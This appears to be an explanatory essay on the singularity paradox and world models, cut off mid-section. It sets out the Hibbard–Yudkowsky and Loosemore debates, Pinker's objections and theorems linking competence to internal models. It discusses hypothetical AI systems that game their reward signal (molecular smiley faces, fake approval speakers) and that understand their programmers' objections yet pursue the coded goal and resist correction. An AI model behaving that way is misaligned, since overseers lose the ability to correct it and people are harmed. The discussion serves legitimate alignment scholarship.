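# Whether capable planning requires an understanding of the world

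## Planning, world models and understanding

The singularity paradox is a puzzle about what people fear from very capable machines. They fear that such a machine would be far better than any human at getting things done, and also that it would misread its instructions in ways that hardly any human would. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2012), in *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*, gave the puzzle its name and put it in one line: "Superintelligent machines are feared to be too dumb to possess commonsense." (The singularity is the supposed moment when machines begin to design better machines and people lose control of what follows.)

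Yampolskiy gives the example of an order to "make all people happy". People would understand roughly what this means: health, money, loving relationships and something good to watch. A superintelligent machine might satisfy the words in other ways. It could kill everybody so that no unhappy people remained, lobotomise the whole population, surgically fix a smile on every face, or give everyone a daily mixture of cocaine, ecstasy and other drugs. Yampolskiy writes that the machine would choose between methods only by which was fastest or cheapest, and such a machine clearly lacks common sense.

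None of these schemes would be easy. A machine that set out to operate on eight billion faces would have to find or build surgeons, keep the supplies moving and deal with everyone who objected. A machine that could manage this would seem to know a good deal about people. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) raise this worry about instrumental intelligence, their term for skill at finding means to whatever goal a system has. At a superhuman level, this skill would seem to require an understanding of agents, intentions and even ethical reflection. They still grant that a machine with only the instrumental skill is possible.

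The difficulty of the puzzle depends on what planning requires and what counts as understanding, and people use both "planning" and "understanding" in several senses.

### A robot in a corridor

An agent is a system that chooses actions. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. Researchers in this field describe an agent and its surroundings with a few standard terms, which a small example can illustrate. A robot stands in a corridor of three cells, numbered 1 to 3, with a wall at each end. It starts in cell 1, and its goal is to reach cell 3.

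The *state* is the condition of the surroundings at a given moment, which here is just the robot's cell. The *actions* are left and right. The *transition function* gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action taken. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define it as P(s′ | s, a), the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. If the robot's wheels never slip, every probability in the corridor is 0 or 1, and the whole function fits in six entries:

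| Current cell | Next cell after "left" | Next cell after "right" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |

With slippery wheels, the entry for going right from cell 2 might become "cell 3 with probability 0.9, cell 2 with probability 0.1".

*Planning* means choosing actions by working out their likely consequences before acting. A planning robot in cell 1 looks up both actions and finds that left leaves it where it is and right leads to cell 2. It then looks up cell 2 and finds that right leads to the goal. Before moving, it has a plan to go right twice.

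A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each situation. "Go right in every cell" is a policy, and it takes the robot to cell 3 just as the plan does, although the rule doesn't record where "right" leads. The robot might have got the rule by planning, by trial and error, or from an engineer, and someone watching it could not tell which. If the goal changes to cell 1, the planner finds "left" from the same table, while the robot with the fixed rule drives into the far wall. To serve several goals, a policy has to take the goal as an input. Richens and colleagues define the agents they study this way, as maps from the goal and the history so far to the next action.

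Zhu (2026) explains in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that the history matters because an agent often cannot observe the full state. If the robot's only sensor detects whether it is touching a wall, cells 1 and 3 look alike, and the robot has to combine the sensor reading with a record of its own moves to work out where it is.

*Optimiser* is a broader term than *planner*. It covers any system or process that reliably pushes the world towards states that rank high on some criterion, whether or not it works out consequences first. In this corridor, the robot with the fixed rule is an optimiser, although it does no planning.

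### Four meanings of "world model"

Many leading researchers think that AI systems need world models. A September 2025 article in Quanta Magazine names Yann LeCun, Demis Hassabis and Yoshua Bengio among them. Researchers agree much less on what the phrase means. Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, calls it a buzzword with no single accepted definition. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 400 works. It found that computer-vision researchers use the phrase for video generators, which they judge by how real the frames look, while reinforcement-learning researchers use it for predictors, which they judge by whether an agent does its task better. Two groups can therefore both announce progress on world models without having results that can be compared. Four meanings matter for the singularity paradox.

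The most modest notion of a world model is a **representation of the current state**. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) adopt this definition in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* and explicitly exclude the effects of actions. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network receives camera images of a living room. The network has a world model if some simple function can read the robot's position on a floor plan from the network's internal activity. The function has to be simple because a complicated one could work out the position itself, and we would then learn little about the network. The model counts as learned only if no equally simple function can find the position from the raw images.

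On this definition, good behaviour alone does not prove that a system has a world model. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every board position in noughts and crosses from a stored list of move sequences, and that it would be unhelpful to say such a program had a model of the game. A state representation can also be about a person. In one of their examples, a network that other researchers had trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews had a single unit that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased or displeased.

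A **predictor of what actions do** contains more than a record of the current state. The corridor robot could accurately record that it is in cell 2 but have no information about what "right" would do there. Richens and colleagues use "world model" only for an approximation of the transition function with bounded error, which they distinguish from a representation of the state alone. Planning uses this information about the results of actions, so the unqualified phrase "world model" is best used to mean information inside a system from which one can predict those results.

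Chu and colleagues distinguish predictors that are accurate one step ahead from those that can simulate a long sequence of actions. A predictor that is right 95 per cent of the time at each step, with independent errors, gets all twenty steps of a run right only about 36 per cent of the time. For simulation, Chu and colleagues also require that changing an action changes the predicted future in a sensible direction, and that the predicted future obeys the laws of its domain, so that solid objects do not pass through each other. Zhu stresses, however, that a model captures only selected properties for a purpose. The corridor table, for example, works just as well without the colour of the walls.

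The next kind of model is a **model of causes that survives changes in the world**. Suppose someone crosses the wires to the robot's motor, so that the command "right" now drives it left and "left" drives it right. All six entries in the table are now wrong, and the table holds no information about why. A robot whose model has separate parts for the command, the motor, the wheels and the walls can repair one part and keep the rest. Richens and Everitt (2024) discuss such a model in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. It is a causal model of the process that generates an agent's data, and the agent can use it to work out good policies after conditions shift. Kori and Russo (2026) also argue, in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, that generating realistic output is not enough, and that a useful world model must capture the properties and interactions of things that explain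 why a system behaves as it does.

Mitchell reports a comparison by Jacob Andreas of MIT that helps to distinguish these. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be tomorrow. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier. The steps from state to prediction to cause are the same as in the corridor, although an orrery predicts only motion, not the results of anyone's choices.

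The remaining meaning is a **grasp of what a person meant**, and Yampolskiy's example depends on it. Suppose the robot's owner says "go to the last cell" because the charger is there, and a visitor then moves the charger to cell 1. The robot drives to cell 3 and its battery runs out. All six entries in its transition table are correct, but none of them covers the owner's reason for the instruction. A person would infer that reason using common sense, the everyday knowledge of things and people that lets someone tell what an instruction does and does not ask for.

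Chu and colleagues treat the social world of beliefs, goals and norms as a domain with its own laws, for two reasons. People's beliefs about a social situation change it, whereas beliefs about a falling brick do not affect its fall. Conventions about what *should* happen also govern social events, alongside facts about what will. A simulated character who forgets a promise, or breaks one without consequences, is the same sort of error as a ball that falls upwards, but a physics engine will not detect it.

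### Understanding as a structure-sensitive model

Some philosophers identify understanding with competence. On Robert Brandom's view, to understand arithmetic is to have mastered the moves. That would settle too much of the present dispute by definition, since nobody could then be competent without understanding. Queloz and Beckmann, in *Why We Care About Understanding* (September 2026), instead treat competence as a fact about behaviour and understanding as a fact about how a mind is organised. On their definition, a system understands a domain if and only if it has a mental model that is sensitive to the domain's structure and that helps it predict and compress the domain's data.

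"Structure" here means the connections between parts. A novice driver may know the rule to pull over when the temperature gauge reaches red. A mechanic knows that the radiator cools the fluid that keeps the engine from overheating, and that a faulty thermostat can block the flow. Both will pull over, but only the mechanic can work out which repair will help with a fault that neither has met before. In this account, understanding explains why competence carries over to new cases.

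Compression comes in because whatever a model predicts, nobody needs to store separately. Let D be a set of observations, M a model, and L the length of a description in bits. The model compresses the observations when

L(M) + L(D | M) < L(D),

that is, when the model together with a list of what it fails to predict takes less space than the observations written out in full. Stretch the corridor to 1,000 cells and the transition table grows to 2,000 entries. One line does the same work: right adds one to the cell number, left subtracts one, and the walls stop the robot. If a builder then adds a cell, the line still holds once the robot has the position of the new wall. The old table has no row for cell 1,001 and a wrong entry for going right from cell 1,000.

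But a system can compress data without understanding what the data describe. Queloz and Beckmann compare Johannes Kepler, who reduced Tycho Brahe's long record of planetary positions to three laws, with a stenographer who copies the record in shorthand. Both shorten the record, but only Kepler's laws predict where Venus will be next month, because the shorthand captures regularities in the notation. One therefore has to ask which structure a successful system has picked up, and in which domain.

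Queloz and Beckmann list fallible signs by which people recognise understanding: explaining the principle behind something, predicting new data, coping with hard cases, answering what-if questions, and making errors that follow a pattern. Because the ability to explain is only a sign of understanding and not part of its definition, a system could understand a domain through a model too complicated for anyone to state or teach. They call this opaque understanding and think many current deep-learning systems have it.

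They also allow that robust competence can rest on things other than understanding. Achilles wins his battles mostly through strength, speed and trained reflexes, and any mental model of combat contributes at most a little. They thus explain what understanding adds to competence without claiming that every competence requires it.

### Three claims that people run together

People who find the singularity paradox reassuring argue, roughly, that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would be too clever to misread its orders. This argument contains three separate claims.

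(a) Competence requires an accurate model of how the world behaves.

(b) Such a model includes what people mean by their instructions.

(c) A system that grasps what a person meant will act on it.

The reassurance assumes that the happiness machine would have to model the world well to succeed, that its model would have to include the speaker's meaning, and that the machine would have to be guided by that meaning where it differs from the wording. If any of these assumptions is false, the inference fails, although this does not show that the machine would do harm.

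A person who denies (a) can start from the robot that always goes right, which reaches its goal with no table inside it, and argue that much larger feats are possible in the same way. Whether this is right depends largely on what "competence" and "accurate" mean. Reaching any goal in any building demands more than reaching one goal in one corridor, and needing a predictor of actions does not by itself imply needing a model of causes.

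Others accept only (a). They may agree that a capable planner must have an accurate model of whatever its plans depend on, but think this model could cover floors, doors, markets and machinery while omitting the purposes behind its instructions or getting them badly wrong. By Queloz and Beckmann's definition, the planner would understand some domains but not what its owner wants.

One can also accept (a) and (b) and deny (c). What the owner meant is then another fact in the system's model, like the position of the charger. A tenant can see what a landlord intended by a badly drafted lease and still hold the landlord to the wording. So a system's correct report of what its owner wanted is evidence for (b), but evidence on (c) has to come from what the system then does. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less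 any final goal, is one general reason to doubt (c).

(c) does not depend on (a) either. An assistant might try to do what it thought its owner meant and still be wrong about the floor plan.

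## The argument that a dangerous system must have common sense

Critics of the disaster scenarios have made the reassuring argument many times since 2006, usually in a sentence or two. Written out, it has three premises:

1. To overpower people, a system needs a broad and accurate model of the world.
2. A model that broad and accurate includes what the programmers meant by the goal they gave the system.
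3. A system confused enough to misread its goal would be confused about other things too, and would never become powerful.

The conclusion is that no system able to overpower people will do so because it misunderstood them. Premises 1 and 2 together support this based on what such a system must know. Premise 3 supports it separately, based on how the system must have behaved during development. But the conclusion rules out only misunderstanding. To show that such a system would be safe, the argument also needs claim (c), that a system will act on what it understands. Critics seldom state that claim, though most of the disagreement is about it.

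The argument also doesn't rule out smaller harms, since a stupid machine can still hurt people. Bundy (2016) argues in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* that the real threat comes from machines that are too dumb, and that they endanger individuals rather than humanity.

### A galaxy of smiling faces

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that designers should make a superintelligent machine value human happiness. The machine would learn to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language, and the designers would then hard-wire this recogniser. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used the proposal as an example of failure in a book chapter he circulated in draft in 2006. He asked whether a network that had learned to tell smiling faces from frowning ones would put a tiny picture of a smiley face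 in the same class as a smiling human. If so, a machine with enough power might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces, because its recogniser would count each one as a success.

Hibbard (2006), in the email *Re: Two draft papers*, objected that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and that smiley faces would not fool it. Two years earlier, he had also dropped the idea of hard-wiring. In his newer design, the recogniser kept learning, with people's agreement as its reward, while other parts of the machine learned whatever behaviour produced happiness by the recogniser's standard. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, objected more sharply that Yudkowsky's machine was clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a person.

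In his answer of 12 June 2006, Yudkowsky distinguishes two abilities that this charge confuses: telling a smiley face from a human smile, and deciding whether both belong under "happiness". A superintelligence could certainly do the first, but so could an ordinary network, because the two are different patterns of pixels and a program can detect that by checking whether two files are identical. The second can't be settled from the pixels alone.

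In Yudkowsky's example, the designers label fifteen pictures. Three human smiles get a plus, and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car get a minus. The machine must then classify eighteen new things, including two human smiles, three smiley faces, some galaxies and some nanofactories. There are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways to sort eighteen things into plus and minus, and all of them fit the fifteen labels. A sensible learner would discard nearly all of them as arbitrary. But "smiling humans" and "anything smile-shaped" are both simple rules, and the first gives two pluses while the second gives five. The labels don't favour either rule, and more computing power doesn't help. Yudkowsky compares this to a network that was supposed to find camouflaged tanks in photographs but learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. He writes that a network the size of a planet would have failed in the same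 way on the same examples.

He thought Hibbard's newer design had the same weakness. If the machine's reward is human agreement, tiny loudspeakers that say "Yes! Good job!" might count as agreement.

In his reply of 15 June, Hibbard appeals to consensus. People agree almost unanimously that a molecular smiley face is not a human, he argues, and this sort of agreement is how they know what others mean. He writes that a sufficiently intelligent mind will learn to classify as people do if its reward for learning classifications is to agree with them. With this condition he concedes a good deal, because intelligence alone no longer guarantees the human classification, which now depends on the designers' choice of reward. It is still unclear whether the designers have managed to reward agreement itself or only something that usually accompanies it.

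The charge of contradiction fails because a machine can contain both a world model that distinguishes smiley faces from people as clearly as we do and a fixed recogniser that supplies the score. It would use the model to make plans and the recogniser to rank them, and the model would correctly represent the molecular pictures as molecular pictures. Hibbard's complaint about fairness is stronger, because this defence best fits a recogniser that the designers froze before the machine became clever, and he had already abandoned that design.

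### The dopamine drip

Richard Loosemore, then at Wells College in New York State, sided with Hibbard and thought the fault lay in the kind of machine the scenarios assume. His paper *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) begins with a case from the psychologist Gary Marcus, in which an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. In a variant by Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, the later name of Yudkowsky's institute), a superintelligence rewires people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this, and Loosemore finds it odd to call a machine that proposes the same thing superintelligent.

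An obvious safeguard is checking code, a part of the program that compares what the machine is about to do with what its programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky called this an extremely good idea in a 2011 paper, but he warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that has to consult its programmers before acting would rewire them before asking. In the expanded 2015 version of his own paper, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he adds that the scenario works only if efficiency outranks every other instruction, and that designers need not rank it that way. He has a point, because "ask before you act" sets the order of events, whereas "maximise satisfaction" gives the machine a quantity to increase, and Yudkowsky's example is evidence only against the second kind of instruction. A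 designer would still have to write the rule so that it covered every way of influencing the programmers' answer.

Loosemore traces the bad behaviour to a design that he calls Canonical Logical AI. Its knowledge consists of symbols, each with a clear meaning, joined into statements that carry some degree of truth. A separate component manages motivation. It holds goal statements, breaks them down into sub-goals, and gives each possible state of the world a number, the *utility*, for how far the system prefers it. The system then looks for the plan with the highest expected utility. For a plan *a* with possible outcomes *s*, this is

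EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s),

that is, the utility of each outcome multiplied by its probability under the plan, added up over all the outcomes. The probabilities P come from the world model and the utilities U from the goal component.

He contrasts this with *swarm relaxation*, or weak constraint relaxation, in which a system consists of a great many small elements, most of which have no clear meaning on their own. Each element keeps adjusting its state to satisfy the constraints that link it to others. A constraint is weak if the system can violate it at a penalty. People read a smudged word in much the same way, settling on the word that best fits the shapes of the letters and the sense of the sentence. Loosemore expects motives to work like this too. The system would then reject a plan to put everybody on a drip, because the plan would clash with a huge number of things it had learned about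 people. He counts about seven billion swarm relaxation systems with human-level intelligence, all of them people, and no logic-based ones.

The world's seven billion people show that general intelligence doesn't need a separate component containing a utility function. They are weaker evidence that a generally intelligent system would be safe, because people often know what others want and ignore it.

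Loosemore's central charge is that the scenarios depend on a **Doctrine of Logical Infallibility**, under which no evidence of faulty reasoning can make the machine reconsider a conclusion it has reached. Yet a superintelligence would know a lot about its own failings. Its abstract symbols apply only loosely to the world, and its probabilities contain errors. It has to cut its searches short, and the result can depend on where it stops. The techniques behind its reasoning engine may themselves be under revision. The machine would therefore know that it is fallible but have to act as if it were not. Loosemore thinks that no coherent system could tolerate this conflict, and that a logic-based machine would notice it and redesign itself along swarm-relaxation lines, with the checking code kept as secure as possible.

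The 2015 version adds the reasoning behind premise 3. If the machine ignores a gigantic inconsistency over the dopamine drip, it presumably ignored others throughout its development, and it is then hard to see how it became superintelligent.

### Brilliant machines and careless builders

The psychologist Steven Pinker has brought the argument to a much wider audience. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), he lists the drip, the jars and the smiley faces, along with a machine that floods a town to maintain the water level behind a dam. He calls these scenarios self-refuting because they need an AI brilliant enough to turn one chemical element into another and redesign the human brain, yet "so imbecilic that it would wreak havoc" through simple misunderstandings. Pinker argues that interpreting what a speaker intends in context is part of intelligence, so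 engineers could not forget to install it. In an earlier version of the essay, published in Popular Science as *We're told to fear robots* (2018), he also writes that only a robot in a television comedy would respond to "Kill the light" by pulling out a pistol and shooting it.

Melanie Mitchell made a similar remark at the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, where she and Yann LeCun argued against the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. She called it a fallacy to think that a machine could be smarter than humans in all respects and still lack a common-sense understanding of humans. Such a machine, she argued, would understand why people had asked it to fix climate change and know that they did not want to be killed.

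Pinker's own account of intelligence fits badly with this argument. In the same essay he describes intelligence as a contraption of gadgets, each with knowledge about some domain, and says a real system has to acquire this knowledge one domain at a time. If so, a machine could be excellent at chemistry and very bad at working out what speakers mean. He also writes that goals are extraneous to intelligence, and that being smart is not the same as wanting something. If that is right, a machine that interprets a speaker correctly has a belief about what the speaker wants, but something else has to make the machine want it too.

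Mitchell's version of the argument avoids the problem of separate domains, because a machine that is better than people at everything is also better at understanding people. But her premise covers only such machines, and a machine might be dangerous without being better than people at everything.

Pinker has another argument, which would hold even if machines had no common sense. He doubts that people smart enough to design an omnipotent AI would give it control of the universe without first testing how it works. Engineers develop technology in small steps, testing and adjusting it as they go. Since the early twentieth century, advanced societies have cut deaths in industry, transport and the home by more than 95 per cent.

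Pinker explains that they did so largely by learning from accident statistics, a method that needs accidents a society can survive and study. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading guide to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, lists the lack of a second try as one feature of the failures that concern Bostrom. Testing can also miss faults that appear only later. Yudkowsky's smiley-face machine works well throughout its development, when it can raise its score only by making humans smile, and goes wrong once it can manufacture something else that raises its score. A good record with cars and factories is therefore limited evidence about a machine whose behaviour changes when its powers grow, even if its builders are not reckless.

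### A machine that knows and is unmoved

Yudkowsky thinks critics imagine a ghost in the machine. In the 2011 paper, which Loosemore quotes at length, he describes people who picture an AI as an agent with its own character that receives the programmers' code as instructions. Such an agent could read the code, see what the programmers intended and correct their mistake. But no agent exists apart from the code. If the machine inspects and repairs its own program, some part of that program makes it do so, and programmers can get that part wrong too.

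Loosemore answers that checking code is enough, without a ghost. Yudkowsky agrees that such code is worth having, but the two disagree about how hard it is to write and whether a sufficiently intelligent machine would end up with it anyway.

Suppose a machine maximises expected utility, and its utility function measures dopamine in human brains. A successful dopamine drip would score 100, a successful programme of ordinary improvements to people's lives would score 40, and failure at either would score 0. If each plan has a 0.9 chance of success, the drip has an expected utility of 90 and the improvements 36. When the programmers protest, the machine understands them perfectly, predicts resistance and lowers the drip's chance of success to 0.6. The drip still has the higher expected utility, 60 against 36. The protest changes the machine's probability estimate because it is evidence about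 what people will do, but it doesn't change the utility function, because nothing in this machine makes that function depend on what the programmers want.

The opening comment in a 2015 online discussion of Loosemore's paper, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, defends Yudkowsky in this way. The machine revises its beliefs when people object, and accepts that its programmers now regard its goal as a mistake. Its actions hardly change, because they follow from its goal and the beliefs that bear on it. *Superintelligence 12* likewise says that such a smart machine would know what we meant, but that its goal is to make us smile. A later participant in the 2015 discussion points out that people treat evolution the same way. We can infer what natural selection was steering us towards, and we happily subvert it for our own ends.

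Programmers would have difficulty simply telling the machine to do what they mean, because they write the goal into an early system, the *seed*, which is not yet very clever. The system that could explain to them what they meant exists only later, after the seed has improved itself, and the seed chooses its improvements by the standards it already has. Programmers could include an instruction like "when you understand what we meant, adopt that as your goal". But they have to express this in code at the start, when nothing in the machine understands "what we meant", so they have to supply their own criterion for it. If the criterion is slightly off, the later system may see the error clearly and have no motive to correct it, which defenders of the scenarios compare to a genie who knows what the wisher meant and doesn't care.

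Programmers may still be able to write safe instructions, but the reply shows that they must do so without help from the intelligence the system will have later. The reply also assumes that the goal stays fixed as the system becomes more intelligent, and some philosophers deny that a system which really understood its goal would keep it unchanged.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives a similar answer in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had doubted that a program could be smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of goals set by humans, yet not understand the problems it was causing them. Russell replies that the machine may well be aware of the problems. If the best plan for reaching its goal harms people, the harm must concern something they value that the goal left out, so the machine has no reason to treat the harm as a problem.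 He likewise answers Pinker that a machine can be excellent at balancing conflicting goals but can balance only the goals it has, which need not include everything people care about.

### The gardener with a flamethrower

Loosemore had met this reply many times and thought it missed his point. In the 2015 discussion he offers a simpler case. A superintelligent gardener has the goal of picking some strawberries, and its planning mechanism concludes with certainty that it should use a flamethrower. The machine knows all about strawberries and fire, can predict that smears of charcoal will arrive in the kitchen, and hears the people there protesting. If it goes ahead, it acts as though its planning mechanism were always right, even though it knows the mechanism has just blundered. He says this is all he meant by the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. A machine that regularly made such plans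 might carry the baby out to the compost heap when it had intended to reply to a move in a postal chess game, and it would be no threat to humanity.

He is right about the gardener, but the gardener and the nanny differ in a way that matters:

| Machine and plan | Does the plan achieve the goal the machine has? | Does it achieve what people meant? |
|---|---|---|
| Gardener told to pick strawberries, with a flamethrower | No | No |
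| Nanny whose goal is happiness as people understand it, with a dopamine drip | No | No |
| Nanny whose goal is a level of brain chemistry, with a dopamine drip | Yes | No |

Charred strawberries are useless by the gardener's own standard. The drip is just as foolish if the nanny's goal is happiness in the ordinary sense, which is how Loosemore reads the story. In the comments under his 2015 essay, he explains that he used "benevolence" in its normal human sense and not for whatever the programmers had coded. His opponents mean the nanny whose goal is about brain chemistry. One of them uses B001 for the coded goal and B002 for the goal the programmers would have preferred, and asks why a machine programmed to maximise B001 would rewrite itself to maximise B002. Knowing that it might be wrong gives the machine a reason to check whether the drip will raise B001, but no reason to prefer B002.

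Premise 3 therefore holds only for confusion that makes a system defeat its own goal. If a system is wrong about chemistry or computer security, its plans fail, and it stays weak unless it improves. A goal that differs from what people meant causes no such failures, unless somebody notices the difference and steps in. A participant in the 2015 discussion gives the example of software that plans radiation treatment from images of a tumour. If the software optimises a slightly wrong quantity, patients do worse, however well it optimises.

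A stronger rejoinder is that no competent builder would produce the nanny. Loosemore agrees that certain planning mechanisms would behave as the scenarios describe, but he thinks they could never support a superintelligence. In a system of weak constraints, thousands of constraints would have to fail independently and at the same time for the system to choose a monstrous plan. An opponent in the discussion replies that they needn't fail, because other constraints can outweigh them. For example, intelligent people with the usual human scruples have at times supported forced sterilisation. The opponent also asks what the system would learn to aim at, since people disagree about what a friendly machine should do, whereas a network that interprets a picture has a correct answer to settle on.

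Loosemore's design would probably reduce the risk that one badly written line determines what the whole system does. But knowing a lot about people doesn't settle how much weight their wishes should get against everything else. Giving the machine the right goal is therefore still a problem, because somebody has to build in or train in the right weighting.

The defenders do much less to undermine premises 1 and 2. Yudkowsky and Bostrom accept that a superintelligence would model the world well and would know what its programmers meant. Richens and colleagues have also given premise 1 some formal support by proving a theorem that links the ability to reach many goals with a model of what actions do. Premise 2 is plausible for any system that gets its way by persuading or deceiving people, since it has to understand what they mean. It is less secure for a system that would gain power mainly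 through machines and materials.

### Two different machines

Pinker and Hibbard criticise the idea of a machine that misunderstands what people want. Much of this criticism does not apply to Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Russell, who describe a machine that understands what people want but is not motivated to act on it. The confusion is partly due to the defenders' own language, which a reader could reasonably take to mean that the danger is stupidity. Loosemore quotes Muehlhauser and his co-author Louie Helm on a "Golem Genie" that recognises only precise specifications of rules and values and acts in ways that violate common sense. Yampolskiy writes of superintelligent machines being too dumb to possess common sense, which describes a failure of understanding.

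The two sides also assume different designs. A participant in the 2015 discussion noticed that the defenders picture a separate goal component, so they think a builder would have to add something for the machine's knowledge of human wishes to affect its goal. Loosemore pictures a system made of the same stuff throughout, so he thinks a builder would have to add something to keep that knowledge from affecting the goal. Each side reasons correctly from its assumption but considers it too obvious to state. Another participant suggested dropping the word "superintelligent" and asking whether anyone could build a machine that was "superclever but not superwise". The two sides could disagree about that question while still discussing the same machine.

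The original dispute mostly assumed that programmers would write the goal by hand, or at least fix it before the machine became intelligent, as Hibbard's first proposal did with its learned recogniser. With trained systems, developers can instead shape the goals after the system has learned a great deal about people and language. Its understanding of what the developers meant may therefore be available while its goals are forming, and experiments can test whether that understanding governs its behaviour.

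## Why agents that can reach many goals must encode a model

The argument that a dangerous system must have common sense starts from the premise that a system would need an accurate model of the world to overpower people. Researchers have tried to prove general claims of this kind for more than fifty years. The early attempt proved little because it concerned systems with a single job. Later attempts succeeded for agents that can reach many different goals.

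### The good regulator theorem

A *regulator* is anything that keeps outcomes steady against disturbances, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, concluded that anyone who builds a successful regulator also builds a model of what it regulates, even if they don't intend to. They thought this gave brain science a theoretical basis, because the brain regulates its owner's chances of survival. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, counts over 1,700 citations of the 1970 paper and says people still debate whether it proves the claim in its title.

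Conant and Ashby measure success by the *entropy* of the outcomes,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

which is zero if the same outcome z always occurs and grows as the outcomes become more varied. The regulator makes a response r to the state s of the system, and r and s together determine the outcome. Suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes makes one response and sometimes another, and that the two lead to different outcomes. It could reduce the entropy by always choosing the response whose outcome is more common overall. A regulator with the lowest possible entropy therefore never varies its responses in a way that affects the outcome, and it might as well settle on one response per state. The simplest optimal regulator thus follows a rule r = h(s), and Conant and Ashby call any such regulator a model of the system. They accept that other regulators can do just as well without being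 models, but describe these as unnecessarily complex.

This is a very weak sense of "model". Suppose a room stays at 20 degrees while its window is shut, whatever the weather, and varies in temperature while the window is open. A device that always keeps the window shut holds the entropy of the room's temperature at zero, so no regulator can beat it. Its rule is "if windy, shut; if calm, shut". By Conant and Ashby's definition, the device is a model of the weather, although it contains no information about the weather. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem establishes only that the best regulator has a deterministic policy, which could be one that always takes the same action.

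John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that a regulator that just copies the system's state to its output would also count as a model. The proof also assumes that the regulator knows the state perfectly, whereas a real one must infer it from its instruments. Li and colleagues think the theorem has little direct use for studying neural networks, because it depends on premises that are very unlikely to hold in practice.

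Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a version that does cover every good regulator. They call an agent a good regulator if, from at least one starting point, it and its surroundings stay within an acceptable set of states forever. An observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them consistently when its sensors change. Even a doorstop qualifies, because the observer can credit it with an unchanging belief that the door is in an acceptable position. The interpretation is informative for a detective who eliminates suspects one by one, who also qualifies. Virgo and colleagues accept that some of the models in their theorem are trivial, and think any theorem of this form has to allow for trivial models.

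The doorstop and the window device work without information because each has only one job. In Wentworth's repaired version of the theorem, the regulator has to be ready for many. It receives some information and stores a summary of it before learning which task it must perform. It must act optimally in whichever task comes up while storing as little as possible. Suppose that whenever two pieces of early information support different estimates of the system's state, at least one possible task calls for different actions. The regulator then has to preserve that difference and can discard everything else. Because it doesn't know which task it will face, its summary must be equivalent to the full probability distribution over the system's states given the early information, which is a real model of the state.

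### The theorem about many goals

Richens and colleagues also rely on variety, but their conclusion is about the results of actions. They assume the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent sees the full state, the transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. The three-cell corridor meets all these conditions, even if the robot's wheels slip.

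The simplest goals specify a set of states to reach or actions to take, and whether this must happen now, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals require the agent to achieve several of these in order, and can join alternative sequences with "or". In one of Richens and colleagues' examples, a maintenance robot faced with a broken machine can carry out a fixed series of repairs, each of which must have the right result, or it can find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, it has to compare the chance that a repair will go wrong with the chance that it won't find an engineer. The *goal depth* n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

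An agent doesn't have to be perfect. It has a *failure rate* of at most δ if, for every goal of depth up to n,

P(the agent reaches the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × (the best possible probability of reaching it).

If the best possible robot would deal with the machine 80 per cent of the time, a robot with δ = 0.1 must do so at least 72 per cent of the time. The definition doesn't restrict how the agent works or how it was trained, except that its policy must be deterministic, meaning it always responds to the same goal and history with the same action.

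Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone with access to the agent's policy can compute an estimate P̂ that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

This holds for every transition in the environment, so the policy contains an approximate copy of the whole transition function. Recovering the model from the policy and the goals is the reverse of planning, which derives a policy from a model and a goal.

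The result bears on an old dispute in robotics. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can arise from direct interaction with it, without explicit internal representations. Many successful agents since then have had no separate component for predicting the world. Richens and colleagues conclude that engineers can leave out this component, but that an agent that succeeds at a wide range of long goals must still learn the same information in some form, and that training it is at least as hard as learning an accurate model.

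### How a wager reveals a probability

The proof is a procedure for getting information from an agent by setting it goals and watching what it does. Suppose the corridor robot's wheels are so worn that the command "right" in cell 2 takes it to cell 3 with probability 0.3 and otherwise leaves it in cell 2. We want to find this probability using only that procedure.

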